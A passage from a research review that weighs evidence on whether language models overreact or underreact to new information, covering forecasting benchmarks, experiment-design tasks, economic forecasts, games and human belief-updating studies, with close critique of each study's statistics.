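These cases were chosen to illustrate failures, so they can't show how often models fail in this way. Karkar and Chopra also didn't estimate how far each forecast should have moved.

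### Beliefs about experiments

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* supplies stronger evidence, from newer models and with statistics designed to detect overreaction. It tested how five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) chose experiments when they could run only a limited number. In one task, the model had to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, solvent, temperature, concentration and ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst). It proposed five experiments in each of ten rounds and saw the results, which came from published data, before starting the next round. The other six datasets covered proteins, peptides, catalysts and similar subjects.

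The researchers wrote each task in three ways to vary how much prior knowledge the models could use. The default prompt named the reaction and the chemicals. A second version replaced most of the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the chemical properties. The "blind" version removed the chemistry, and the model had to find the best combination of, for example, a car, a tree and an animal.

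A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the tested model's reasoning from each round and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option, such as a particular ligand, was to belong to the best combination. The researchers also inferred the tested model's beliefs from how often each option appeared in the proposed experiments. They left one dataset out of this analysis because its options were too hard to separate. Across 13,484 pieces of reasoning, the two estimates correlated at 0.76.

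Even after correction for measurement noise, the models' beliefs moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and the Martingale Score was negative. Both findings held for all three prompts and at every step. Beliefs moved about three times as far on the first update as on a typical later one, which the researchers take as a sign that the first results overwrite most of the prior. The excess movement is better evidence of overreaction than the large first step, which is weak evidence by itself because a Bayesian who starts with no data will also usually learn most from the first results.

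The models overreacted about as much with the blind prompt, which removed the chemistry and so left them almost no relevant knowledge to displace. Their overreaction therefore looks more like reading too much into a handful of results than discarding a good prior.

In at least one task, prior knowledge was hard to overcome. The best ligand for the reaction described above was the obscure CgMe-PPh, while the best-known ligand for that family of reactions is X-Phos. When GPT-5.4 saw the names, it chose X-Phos in 63.3% of its selections and CgMe-PPh in 5.6%. With the blind prompt, it chose X-Phos in 12.3% and CgMe-PPh in 48.5%. Qwen3.5 had a similar but smaller bias against the best ligand, and the other three models showed no significant bias. The researchers conclude that their belief statistics rule out entrenchment, but those statistics are averages, which can obscure a single model that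 keeps choosing a famous answer despite the evidence.

There is also some doubt about the beliefs themselves, because they were overconfident compared with the true results and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. Overconfidence can look like overreaction on these statistics, even after correcting for random noise. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices gave the same result, which is some reassurance, but this check is imperfect because a model that deliberately tries a different ligand in each round will seem to keep changing its beliefs.

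### Sticking to the context

The researchers attribute this to "context-stickiness", meaning that models base their decisions on the data already in the prompt and have trouble reasoning beyond it. They measured this by counting how many components of each proposed experiment differed from the most similar experiment already tried. Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to past experiments than every statistical method in the comparison except one that changes a single component of the best experiment so far.

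The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with more novel choices. Instructing them to consider every candidate and think about reducing uncertainty did not change the measures of exploration.

To test whether the data in the prompt caused the stickiness, the researchers gave the models a statistical tool that learned from all past results and could recommend candidates. In the standard set-up, the model also saw a table of those results. When the researchers deleted the table, leaving the tool as the model's only source of past results, the model chose more uncertain candidates, and its choices matched its stated intentions better. The researchers had also switched off some of the tool's filters when they deleted the table, so they varied the two separately with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the change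 came from removing the table.

This is good evidence that raw results in the prompt make models search too narrowly. It is weaker evidence about overreaction, because the test measured which experiments the models chose, not how much their beliefs changed. Removing the table also didn't clearly improve their performance.

Staying close to past experiments could even be a sign of underreaction. The paper cites an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which language models did no worse when the results of past experiments were randomly shuffled among those experiments. The paper argues that shuffling leaves the same candidates in the prompt, so a model that sticks to its context would keep searching near them. That may be true, but a model that searches near a candidate whether its result was good or bad gives too little weight to the result.

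The tasks are also very different from forecasting the news. The model chooses which evidence to collect, receives the results as numbers, and judges which of many options is best. An article about a possible resignation, by contrast, has a source and a tone, and someone chose to publish it.

### Economic forecasts

Economic tasks resemble ordinary forecasting more closely, and some have a known correct reaction to new information. However, most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and most answer without a separate reasoning phase.

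Overreaction is easiest to see when the latest number is mostly noise. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (2024), ChatGPT ranked stocks by expected performance after seeing their past returns. Its rankings depended on the latest return more than two and a half times as strongly as human rankings did (coefficients of 33.69 and 12.73). The latest return had no detectable relation to the next one, so a good forecaster would have given it very little weight.

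Studies disagree about whether language models overreact to recent demand when ordering stock. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing the day's demand. If demand is independent from day to day and the seller knows its distribution, yesterday's sales should have no effect on today's order, but people tend to chase demand by moving their orders toward recent sales. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B over many rounds and found that language models chased demand more than people do. GPT-4 was the least rational of the three overall, while GPT-4o placed nearly optimal orders. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tested a different set of models that also included GPT-4o, found much less demand-chasing than in people, and often none. So the tendency can't be a fixed property of language models, even on this simple task.

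Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested 11 models in settings where new information should matter a great deal as well as in ones where it should not. They repeated an experiment by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen from 2011, in which people forecast the next day's demand from past figures. One can describe a forecaster's reaction by a number α:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest demand − old forecast)

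In the stable setting, every surprise is temporary, so the right α is 0. In the unstable setting, most surprises are permanent, and the right α is 0.94. The table gives the values for people and four of the larger models.

| Forecaster | α, stable setting | α, unstable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.358 | 0.709 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.403 | 0.515 |
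| GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.261 |

Suppose the forecast was 500 and demand turns out to be 600. In the stable setting, the forecast should stay at 500, but GPT-4 would raise it to about 516, LLaMA-70B to 536 and people to 559. In the unstable setting, the forecast should rise to 594. People would raise it to 589, but GPT-4 would raise it only to 533.

All 11 models overreacted in the stable setting and underreacted in the unstable one, as people do. This only partly supports the overreaction view. When the right α is 0, any positive response counts as overreaction, so overreaction was almost the only possible result in the stable setting. The models also reacted less than people in both settings, so they were better at ignoring noise but worse at following real changes. Gao and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-32B overreacted less as shocks became more persistent.

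Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, tested whether models react equally to good and bad news. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to play either the manager of a household's finances or the chief executive of a firm. In each trial, the model started with an expectation of 3% growth in income or profit. It then received two pieces of news, one about its own income or firm and one about national GDP, each either +5% or −5%. They ran every combination 30 times, for a total of 720 trials.

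In the role of a household, GPT-4o raised its expectation by an average of 4.02 points when both pieces of news were good and lowered it by 7.95 points when both were bad. Wang and Liu compare this to human loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The other models also reacted more to bad news in both roles. Their changes after bad news ranged from 1.1 times as large as those after good news, for DeepSeek-V3 as a chief executive, to 3.3 times as large, for the same model as a household.

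Which news GPT-4o reacted to more strongly depends on what the 5% means. If it is a new growth rate, the good news is 2 points above the 3% baseline and the bad news is 8 points below it. GPT-4o then moved its estimate about 2 points for each point of good surprise and 1 for each point of bad surprise, so it reacted more strongly to the good news. It also overreacted to the good news, since a weighted average of 3% and 5% can't be as high as 7.02%. If the 5% is instead a change from the baseline, the good and bad news are equally large, and GPT-4o reacted about twice as strongly to the bad. The right answer then depends on how far the two pieces of news overlap, which the prompt didn't specify.

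Wang and Liu also fitted a "behavioural Kalman filter" to the answers. A Kalman filter is a standard method for revising an estimate as noisy signals arrive. In their version, a rational forecaster's weights on the prior and the signals should add up to 1. The fitted weights added up to between 1.34 and 2.72. The weight on the prior was always below 1, which Wang and Liu interpret as discounting of the prior. But the prior was 3% in all 720 trials, so the data can't show how the answers would change with a different one. Because good and bad news were equally common, the fitted weight on the prior is the model's average answer divided by 3, and it falls below 1 whenever the bad news moves the average down. Varying the prior would separate the two explanations. A prior of 0% would also show whether the models react more to bad news, because +5% and −5% would then be equally far from the prior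 on either reading.

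## The case that models underreact

The opposing view is that models stay too close to the base rate even when news should move them away from it. A model's training covers trillions of words, while a headline adds perhaps fifteen. Yuan and colleagues argue that what a model learned in training acts as an anchor, and that the model treats the headline as a little more context rather than as evidence that should shift its probability.

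If that is right, models should update less than good human forecasters when news comes in, and their estimates should stop short of near-certainty even when the evidence is overwhelming. Longer reasoning should tend to make them more confident in their initial views. This would also explain why all 11 models that Zhang and colleagues tested updated too little when most changes in demand were permanent.

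### Comparing models with a crowd

The most direct evidence comes from EvolveCast, a test that Yuan and colleagues built from Metaculus, a website where people publish probability forecasts and revise them until a question closes. They used yes-or-no questions posted after October 2023 that had at least 100 individual forecasts. They judged models' updates against the change in the site's aggregate forecast rather than the outcome, because scoring by outcomes would favour a model that gave 100% and happened to be right.

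Metaculus does not record which news moved its forecasters, so the researchers had to infer it. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something might have happened, excluding comments by bots and comments shorter than 20 characters. They then searched Google for articles from the preceding week and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs from 203 questions. They checked 20 pairs by hand and found the article relevant in 90% of them.

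The models were small. Three were versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the others were their counterparts without reasoning training. Each model answered every question twice, first with only the question's opening date and then with the news item's date, title and headline. The researchers recorded whether each model's estimate rose, fell or stayed the same, and compared this with the change in the crowd's estimate.

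The model and the crowd agreed in only 21% to 35% of cases, while picking one of the three labels at random would give 33%. Every model was also further from the crowd's forecast after the news than before it. The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 8-billion-parameter model then agreed with the crowd in nearly 49% of cases, up from 34%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the headlines contained usable information but the models could not turn it into suitable probabilities. However, some of the improvement may have come from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models strongly favouring "still" in this format, since a model that always answered "still" would be right whenever the crowd had not moved.

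In another variant, the prompt included the crowd's forecast for that day. This is probably better evidence than any headline, yet it brought no measurable improvement. This may be the study's strongest evidence for underreaction, though the model may have been too small to identify the forecast as strong evidence.

One result is evidence against underreaction. When the models saw all the news since the question had opened, rather than a single item, agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion one. Both models changed their forecasts more often in cases where the crowd had not changed its own. When asked only for a direction, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "up" in 278 such cases, compared with 221 when it saw a single item. The models moved more when given more text, whether or not the text justified it, which is much closer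 to what Karkar and Chopra describe than to conservatism.

### How the scoring affects the result

EvolveCast's scoring could make even a good forecaster look unresponsive. On its scale from 1 to 10, the smallest change a model could make was about ten percentage points, while the crowd's forecast can change by a single point. Yuan and colleagues treated changes below a minimum threshold as no change, for both the models and the crowd. But unless that threshold was close to ten points, the test would still count many crowd movements too small for a model to match.

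Suppose a perfect forecaster's belief always moves with the crowd's, but she has to round it to the nearest 10%. If the crowd goes from 41% to 44%, her answer stays at 40%, and a test with a threshold of one or two points would count this as a failure to update. Over many questions with different starting points, a three-point move would change her rounded answer only 30% of the time, so she would agree with the crowd on 30% of such questions, about the same as the models.

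The coarse scale can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was just as low with token probabilities, which aren't limited to coarse steps. But token probabilities partly reflect the model's confidence in its wording, so agreement could have been low for a different reason.

Rounding has less effect on the average size of the updates, since an occasional ten-point jump makes up for the many changes that rounding hides. However, EvolveCast measures size by the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which is the same whether the model moved ten points too far or ten points too little. The root-mean-square difference was between 15 and 17 points for every model. We would expect such similar errors if the models barely moved and most of the error came from the crowd's changes. Comparing the models with a forecaster who never moved would test this.

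The researchers also rescaled the human probabilities before comparing them, using the formula

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂(2P)))

where P is the crowd's probability. This leaves 50% unchanged but turns 80% into 66% and 100% into 73%. A model that moved from 50% to 80% along with the crowd would seem to have overshot by 14 points. Above 50%, then, the rescaling makes models look less conservative than they are. Over much of the range below 50% it has a weaker effect in the other direction, so that a fall from 30% to 10% counts as 23 points instead of 20.

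Another doubt concerns P, which Yuan and colleagues describe as the probability the crowd gives to "the correct outcome". If they meant this literally and did not convert the models' answers to match, a model that rightly lowered its forecast on a question that resolved "no" would seem to have moved in the wrong direction.

A more basic problem is that the model and the crowd did not see the same evidence. The crowd's change appears to be measured from the opening of the question to the date of the news item, which could be months, while the model read one headline. A model that moved less than the crowd may have been right to do so. Supplying all the headlines reduced this mismatch but did not help, though headlines are still only part of what forecasters read. The crowd also responds to the passing of time. If an event has a 30% chance of happening within a year, and the chance is the same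 every month, the probability should fall to about 28% after one month without it. If the threshold is low enough, EvolveCast would count that drop as a change the model should have inferred from the news.

EvolveCast shows that these small models tracked the crowd poorly. It is much weaker evidence that they updated their estimates too little, and it provides almost no evidence about models as capable as the ones people use now.

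### How skilled forecasters update

Small updates are not necessarily a fault, since the best human forecasters make them too. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Its main sample was 515 people who had each revised forecasts on at least ten questions. They averaged two forecasts per question and 20 percentage points per revision. "Superforecasters", the top 2% of each season, averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per revision after they earned that status. Eleven points is about the smallest change that EvolveCast's scale allows.

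People who updated more often were more accurate, and so were people who updated in smaller steps. Each relationship held after the researchers controlled for the other habit. Their regression predicts a Brier score of 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale for an untrained forecaster who is otherwise average. The predicted score improves to 0.165 if that forecaster's revisions average 10 points and worsens to 0.195 if they average 31 points. People who often re-entered their old forecast unchanged also did somewhat worse.

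The others would not necessarily have improved by reacting less. Those who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct, and their advantage was much smaller by their last forecast. Frequent updaters started no better than anyone else but improved as the question went on. A language model that makes only small revisions therefore resembles a superforecaster only if its first estimate is good and it keeps revising. If it starts from a poor estimate and barely changes it, it is more like the people who kept re-entering the same number.

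The organizers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training on base rates, combining conflicting sources and responding to new information. In an article for Scientific American, the researchers report that the trained group then updated in smaller, more frequent steps and was more accurate. The training aimed to improve accuracy in general rather than to teach a particular pattern of updating. Better use of base rates could have improved people's first forecasts, leaving them less to revise.

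A crowd's aggregate forecast may itself react too slowly to be a fair standard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) describes the Metaculus forecast as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If a third of the forecasters jump from 60% to 90% and nobody else moves, the median may not change. Many people also revise rarely, so an aggregate will include some forecasts made before the latest news. Bordalo and colleagues found that average economic forecasts can underreact even when the individual forecasters overreact. If the Metaculus median also underreacts, a model that moves less than the median is underreacting by even more than the comparison suggests.

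We can't tell from Spiro's data whether the crowd updates too slowly. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, the crowd's forecast moved only about 6% of the way to the eventual outcome in roughly three months. The crowd may have been slow to react, or there may have been little news about most of the questions. The crowd was accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 over 568 questions, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 0.161 and 0.183. But the models saw only the question and its background, so part of that gap reflects missing information rather than poor judgment.

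### Reasoning that strengthens the first opinion

If training anchors a model's beliefs, we might expect the model to hold on to an opinion while it thinks. He et al. tested this with their Martingale Score, which is positive when beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. They gave six models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4) problems from three domains. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. In the rest, the model had to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

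The models reasoned step by step under three conditions: with no special instructions, with a prompt to question their own opinion, or with a prompt to argue only for it. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt. The mean was 0.037 in forecasting and 0.103 on contested opinions. He and colleagues report a mean of 0.086 for paper reviews, but this is correct only if the three negative scores are counted as positive. With their signs kept, the mean is about 0.057.

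These scores apply to a single step of reasoning. With a score of 0.037, the gap between forecasts of 20% and 80% tends to widen from 60 points to about 62 in one step. If this continued at the same rate, the gap would be 72 points after five steps, without any new evidence.

In forecasting, the mean score was about 0.018 when the prompt asked for self-criticism, 0.031 with no instructions and 0.062 when the prompt asked for one-sided argument. Debate had a larger effect. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. So the entrenchment in forecasting seems to depend on how the model reasons, and is probably not fixed by training.

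He and colleagues also found that more predictable updating went with worse forecasts. Combinations with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, while those with a score of about 0.04 did worse than 0.25. This comparison used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so negative scores counted the same as positive ones and the correlation isn't specific to entrenchment. They did not find the same link for paper reviews, which they attribute to noise in conferences' decisions.

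The entrenchment score may partly measure how a reader responds to an increasingly one-sided argument, rather than how the reasoning model's own beliefs changed. A separate model, the judge, assigned the probabilities. After each step of the reasoning, it was asked for its own belief as "an independent third-party observer". Other judge models and two human raters gave similar numbers, but they all read the same arguments.

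A model could also get a positive score without changing its mind. Suppose it is 80% sure from the start but opens cautiously, so the judge estimates its belief at 65% after the first step. As the model lays out its reasons, the judge's estimate rises to 80%. On a question where the model is 20% sure, the estimate would fall from 35% to 20%. In both cases the belief seems to strengthen, but the model has only expressed it more fully.

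Even if the entrenchment is real, it concerns what models do with their own reasoning, so a model can be entrenched and still overreact to new outside evidence. For example, it might start at 60%, reach 70% through its own reasoning, and then read a report with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The report should lower its estimate to 54%, but if the model treats the ratio as 1/4, the estimate will drop to 37%. This combination would reconcile these positive scores with the negative ones in the biochemical experiments, where the models received fresh results in every round.

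### Staying below the market

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares models that receive outside evidence with prediction markets. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses events from Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of roughly 80%. Every model received the latest market prices and the same news sources, which another model had gathered.

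For propositions that turned out to be true, the models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market did. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%, even when the market price was almost that high. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the market when the price was around 50 or 60 cents, but it too gave lower probabilities at the highest prices. Yang and colleagues attribute these low estimates to the sources, saying that models given outside information "tend to underweight outcomes the market views as almost certain".

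Looking only at propositions that came true can create this pattern without any underreaction. Suppose that half of all propositions are true, that a market's information is right 90% of the time and a model's 80%, and that each forecast is exactly the probability its information supports. On the true propositions, the market's average forecast will be 82% and the model's 68%, because the market has better information. In Prophet Arena the models were given the market price, which should have closed much of that gap, so the gap probably doesn't explain all of their caution. But the comparison is between models and the market, not between models with and without sources, so it can't show that the sources caused the caution.

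All five models that Yang and colleagues highlight were better calibrated than the market over 1,367 events, with average calibration errors of 0.041 to 0.067, against 0.069 for the market. GPT-5 also had a slightly better Brier score than the market (0.184 against 0.187), though the difference is within the margin of error. It may therefore have been reasonable for GPT-5 to discount the most extreme prices. Llama 4 Scout, the most hesitant model, had a worse score of 0.219, so its caution looks more like a mistake.

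Timing gives the underreaction view better support. Several leading models were more accurate than the market when an event was far off, but less accurate when it was near. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how quickly traders take in breaking news. Since the prompt included recent prices, a model could have nearly matched the market by repeating them. The models did worse, which suggests they gave too little weight to those prices, the most informative evidence in the prompt, unless the market price had changed by the time they answered.

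*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), however, cites a study by Nel in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the same market, Kalshi, and mostly less accurate than a forecast based on the base rate alone. This is evidence against a general reluctance to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. But overconfidence in a single forecast doesn't show how the model reacted to news, because the forecast may have been too extreme before any news arrived.

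### Updates that fade over a long game

Games make it possible to calculate the right update exactly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types, each of which chose action A or B with its own fixed probabilities. Suppose one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type should double, whether it happens in round 2 or round 12.

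The researchers obtained the model's belief about the opponent's type by asking for it and by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the type from the language model's internal activations. They then regressed the language model's actual changes in log-odds on the correct changes. A slope of 1 means the updates are about the right size, and a lower slope means they are too small.

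For the beliefs that the probe read from Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was close to 1 in the early rounds and then fell below it. The updates also became less consistent, and by round 10 their correlation with the correct updates was less than half its initial value. The updates shrank similarly in Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and in the models playing a simplified poker game and a word game in which one player has a hidden identity. In those two games, the correlation had halved by the third turn.

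This is better evidence of underreaction than the comparisons with crowds and markets, because the likelihood ratios are known. It also agrees with coherence tests, in which models' updates tend to be smaller than their own estimates of the evidence imply. The main weakness is that the probe shows what can be read from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses to choose its moves. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction the probe had identified, the model's play in the repeated games shifted as expected in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The model's stated beliefs avoid this problem, but in the early rounds they followed Bayes' theorem much less closely than the beliefs read by the probe.

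The updates may fade because the models track the proportion of A's instead of adding up evidence. The tenth action can change that proportion by at most ten percentage points, but a Bayesian would give it as much weight as the first. A forecaster who used only proportions would overreact to short runs and underreact to long ones, so the same habit could produce opposite results in different experiments.

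## The case that it depends on the strength of the evidence and on the model

The same model could overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence if the size of its updates depends too little on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model starts at 50% and multiplies its odds by about 2.2 after one favourable report, however strong the report is. It will always answer 69%, which is too high if the report has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which justifies only 55%, and too low if the ratio is 20, which justifies 95%.

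If models overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, studies that use different evidence will disagree. A study that asks about rumours and daily market moves would find overreaction, while one that asks about court rulings and election results would find underreaction, even in the same model. Telling such a model to react less would improve its response to rumours but worsen its response to rulings.

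A model could also have a good reason to respond this way. Suppose one kind of signal is right 55% of the time and another 95% of the time. If both kinds are equally common and the model can't tell which is stronger, its best answer after either one is 75%. That answer would be perfectly calibrated, although it is too high for the weak signal and too low for the strong one.

This view makes a stricter prediction than general conservatism does. Given the same prior, the same model should go from updating too much to updating too little as the evidence gets stronger.

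### Weak and strong evidence in human experiments

People do show this crossover. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 participants that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck of cards, with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained. They saw one card and gave the probability that it came from each deck. If diamonds make up 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple one, a diamond should raise the probability of green from 50% to 55%. The researchers varied the mix of cards to test 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02 to 20.

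A simple formula fitted the average answers well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here means the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio. If both numbers were 1, the person would be a Bayesian. If the exponent were 0, every signal would move the belief equally far. The table compares this formula's answers with those of a Bayesian and of the model that always moves by 0.8, all from a prior of 50%.

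| Likelihood ratio | Bayesian | People (fitted) | Fixed step of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 51.2% | 52.2% | 69.0% |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 56.0% | 69.0% |
| 1.8 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 88.4% | 69.0% |

People overreacted to evidence with a ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to evidence above it. For the weakest signals, they adjusted their estimates about twice as far as they should have. But their answers still rose steadily with the strength of the evidence, so they were much closer to Bayesian updating than to the fixed step.

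This may explain why early psychologists found so much conservatism. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey of over 500 such experimental conditions from 21 papers. None used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time, so researchers had hardly studied the range where people overreact.

Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's imprecise sense of how strong a signal is. Someone who is unsure of a signal's strength will sensibly assume that it is closer to the usual strength than it looks, which makes weak signals seem stronger and strong ones weaker. The results support this explanation, since participants made smaller errors in both directions if they had more practice at the task or did better on a short test of resisting wrong intuitive answers. If the same explanation applies to language models, more capable ones should overreact less to weak evidence and underreact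 less to strong evidence.

The researchers found a similar pattern in markets. They couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left until the outcome as a proxy. Today's news usually reveals little about where the S&P 500 will be in three months, but a lot about where it will be tomorrow. They inferred beliefs about the index from over 4 million daily option prices. When an option's expiry was far off, these beliefs moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In the last two weeks before expiry, they moved by the right amount or too little. Sports betting showed the same broad pattern. Market prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so they are less direct evidence about beliefs than the card experiment.

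Augenblick and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Griffin and Tversky, which found that people pay too much attention to how extreme a result is and too little to how much data supports it. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails, landing on its favoured side 60% of the time. Three heads in three flips and 18 heads in 33 flips have the same likelihood ratio, about 3.4, because heads lead by three in both cases, but the run of three looks far more impressive. A forecaster who judges this way would react more to a unanimous panel of three experts than to a narrow majority in a large panel, even when the two are equally informative.

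### Inferring a cause and forecasting an outcome

Even when the strength of the evidence is fixed, the direction of the error can depend on the question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) told participants about a firm that was either good or bad. Monthly stock price growth averaged 100 for a good firm and 0 for a bad one. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave either the probability that the firm was good or their expectation of next month's growth.

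Both questions have the same correct answer. If the firm has a 70% chance of being good, its expected growth is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0, or 70. Yet when participants estimated the chance that the firm was good, they underreacted in 61% of answers and overreacted in 24%. When they forecast its growth, they underreacted in 40% and overreacted in 54%.

People seem to have used different shortcuts for judging the firm and forecasting growth. They left their prior unchanged in 30% of their judgments about the firm, but did this less often in their forecasts. In 20% of forecasts they answered exactly 100 or 0, as if the growth figure had settled which kind of firm it was, and in 12% they repeated the figure they had just seen. Showing participants their own probabilities while they forecast had little effect, so the extra arithmetic was not the main problem.

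Studies of language models differ in the same way. Gao and colleagues asked models for the next values in a series and found overreaction, while Sobotka and colleagues asked which type of opponent a model faced and found underreaction in later rounds. The biochemical experiments are an exception, because the models had to infer which options were best and still overreacted. Asking one model both of Fan and colleagues' questions about the same firm would test whether models show the same gap.

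### Does the size of models' updates follow the evidence?

The demand forecasts that Zhang and colleagues collected fit this view well. Between the stable setting and the unstable one, GPT-4's reaction to a surprise grew by only 18% of the amount it should have, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-V3, 37% for LLaMA-70B and 32% for people. GPT-4's reaction therefore depended less than people's on whether the surprise was informative. But with only two settings, we can't tell how the reaction changes between them.

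Card-drawing tasks provide less evidence than the literature implies. According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, language models overreact to weak signals in these tasks, as people do. It cites *Behavioral Economics of AI*, by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), for this claim, but that paper contains no such test.

In that paper's closest experiment, Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of 40 past values of a random series and asked them to forecast the next ones. They then calculated how persistent the series would have to be for the forecasts to make sense. For the next value, the forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied about the right persistence. Those from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash implied too much, and the error was largest when the true persistence was low. When persistence is low, the latest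 value is weak evidence about the next one, so these models overreacted most to the weakest evidence. The experiment does not show the other half of the pattern, underreaction to strong evidence.

The five-period-ahead forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro also implied too much persistence, though this measure may make the error look larger than it is. If the true persistence is 0.2, the latest value should have a weight of 0.2^5 in such a forecast, which is almost zero. A model that gave it a weight of 0.05 would imply a persistence of 0.55.

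*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, by Ilanyan and Jain, offers more direct support. They had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and collected 1,084 of its beliefs about the opponent's hand. For each, they calculated the correct belief based on the cards alone and the correct belief after also accounting for the opponent's actions. The model's updates were 3 to 6 times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that the model's updates were nearly the same size however strong the evidence was.

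The two figures together suggest that the model was both overreacting and underreacting. In a regression of the model's updates on the correct ones, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If that ratio is between 3 and 6, the slope is between 0.18 and 0.36. This means that when the correct update was larger, the model made only about a fifth to a third of the extra movement, and the rest of its movement was unrelated to the evidence.

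A fixed step size probably doesn't fully explain a correlation of 0.06. If the correct updates followed a bell curve centred on zero, a model that always moved by the same amount in the right direction would have a correlation of about 0.8 with them. A correlation of 0.06 would mean that the model often moved in the wrong direction, unless only the sizes of the updates were compared.

Random variation in the model's answers is not enough to explain the result either. It would make the updates look too large, but it would also lower their correlation with the evidence. If the model's underlying updates were correct and random variation accounted for the rest, updates 3 to 6 times too large would have a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.33 with the evidence.

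The model's starting estimates of the opponent's hand were also poor. It gave "trash" hands a 17% probability, while the benchmark gave them 66%. Ilanyan and Jain describe its behaviour as belief inertia, because its beliefs were closer to the cards-only benchmark than to the one that included the opponent's actions. That difference was small, at 0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to about 1. The fixed-size pattern matters more, but it comes from one model, released in 2024, playing one game.

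### Larger models

If the problem is an imprecise sense of how strong evidence is, models that know more should have less of it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tests this with its Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For two competing claims A and B and a piece of evidence E, it compares:

expected update = log [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

observed update = log [P(A | E) / P(B | E)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

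The coefficient is the correlation, over many cases, between how strongly the evidence favours one claim over another and how far it shifts the model's probabilities for those claims. All the probabilities are calculated from the model's token probabilities. In one case, the claims are that the speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured how much more probable the sentence was after one author's name than after the other, then checked whether reading it shifted the model's probabilities for the names by a matching amount. They used 6,460 such cases from ten categories.

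Larger models had higher coefficients, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters across five model families. The coefficient was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. The share of updates that went in the expected direction rose from 64% to 76%. The improvement is slow, however. In the Llama 3 family, the coefficient rose from 0.66 at 1.2 billion parameters to 0.74 at 8 billion, or by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in size.

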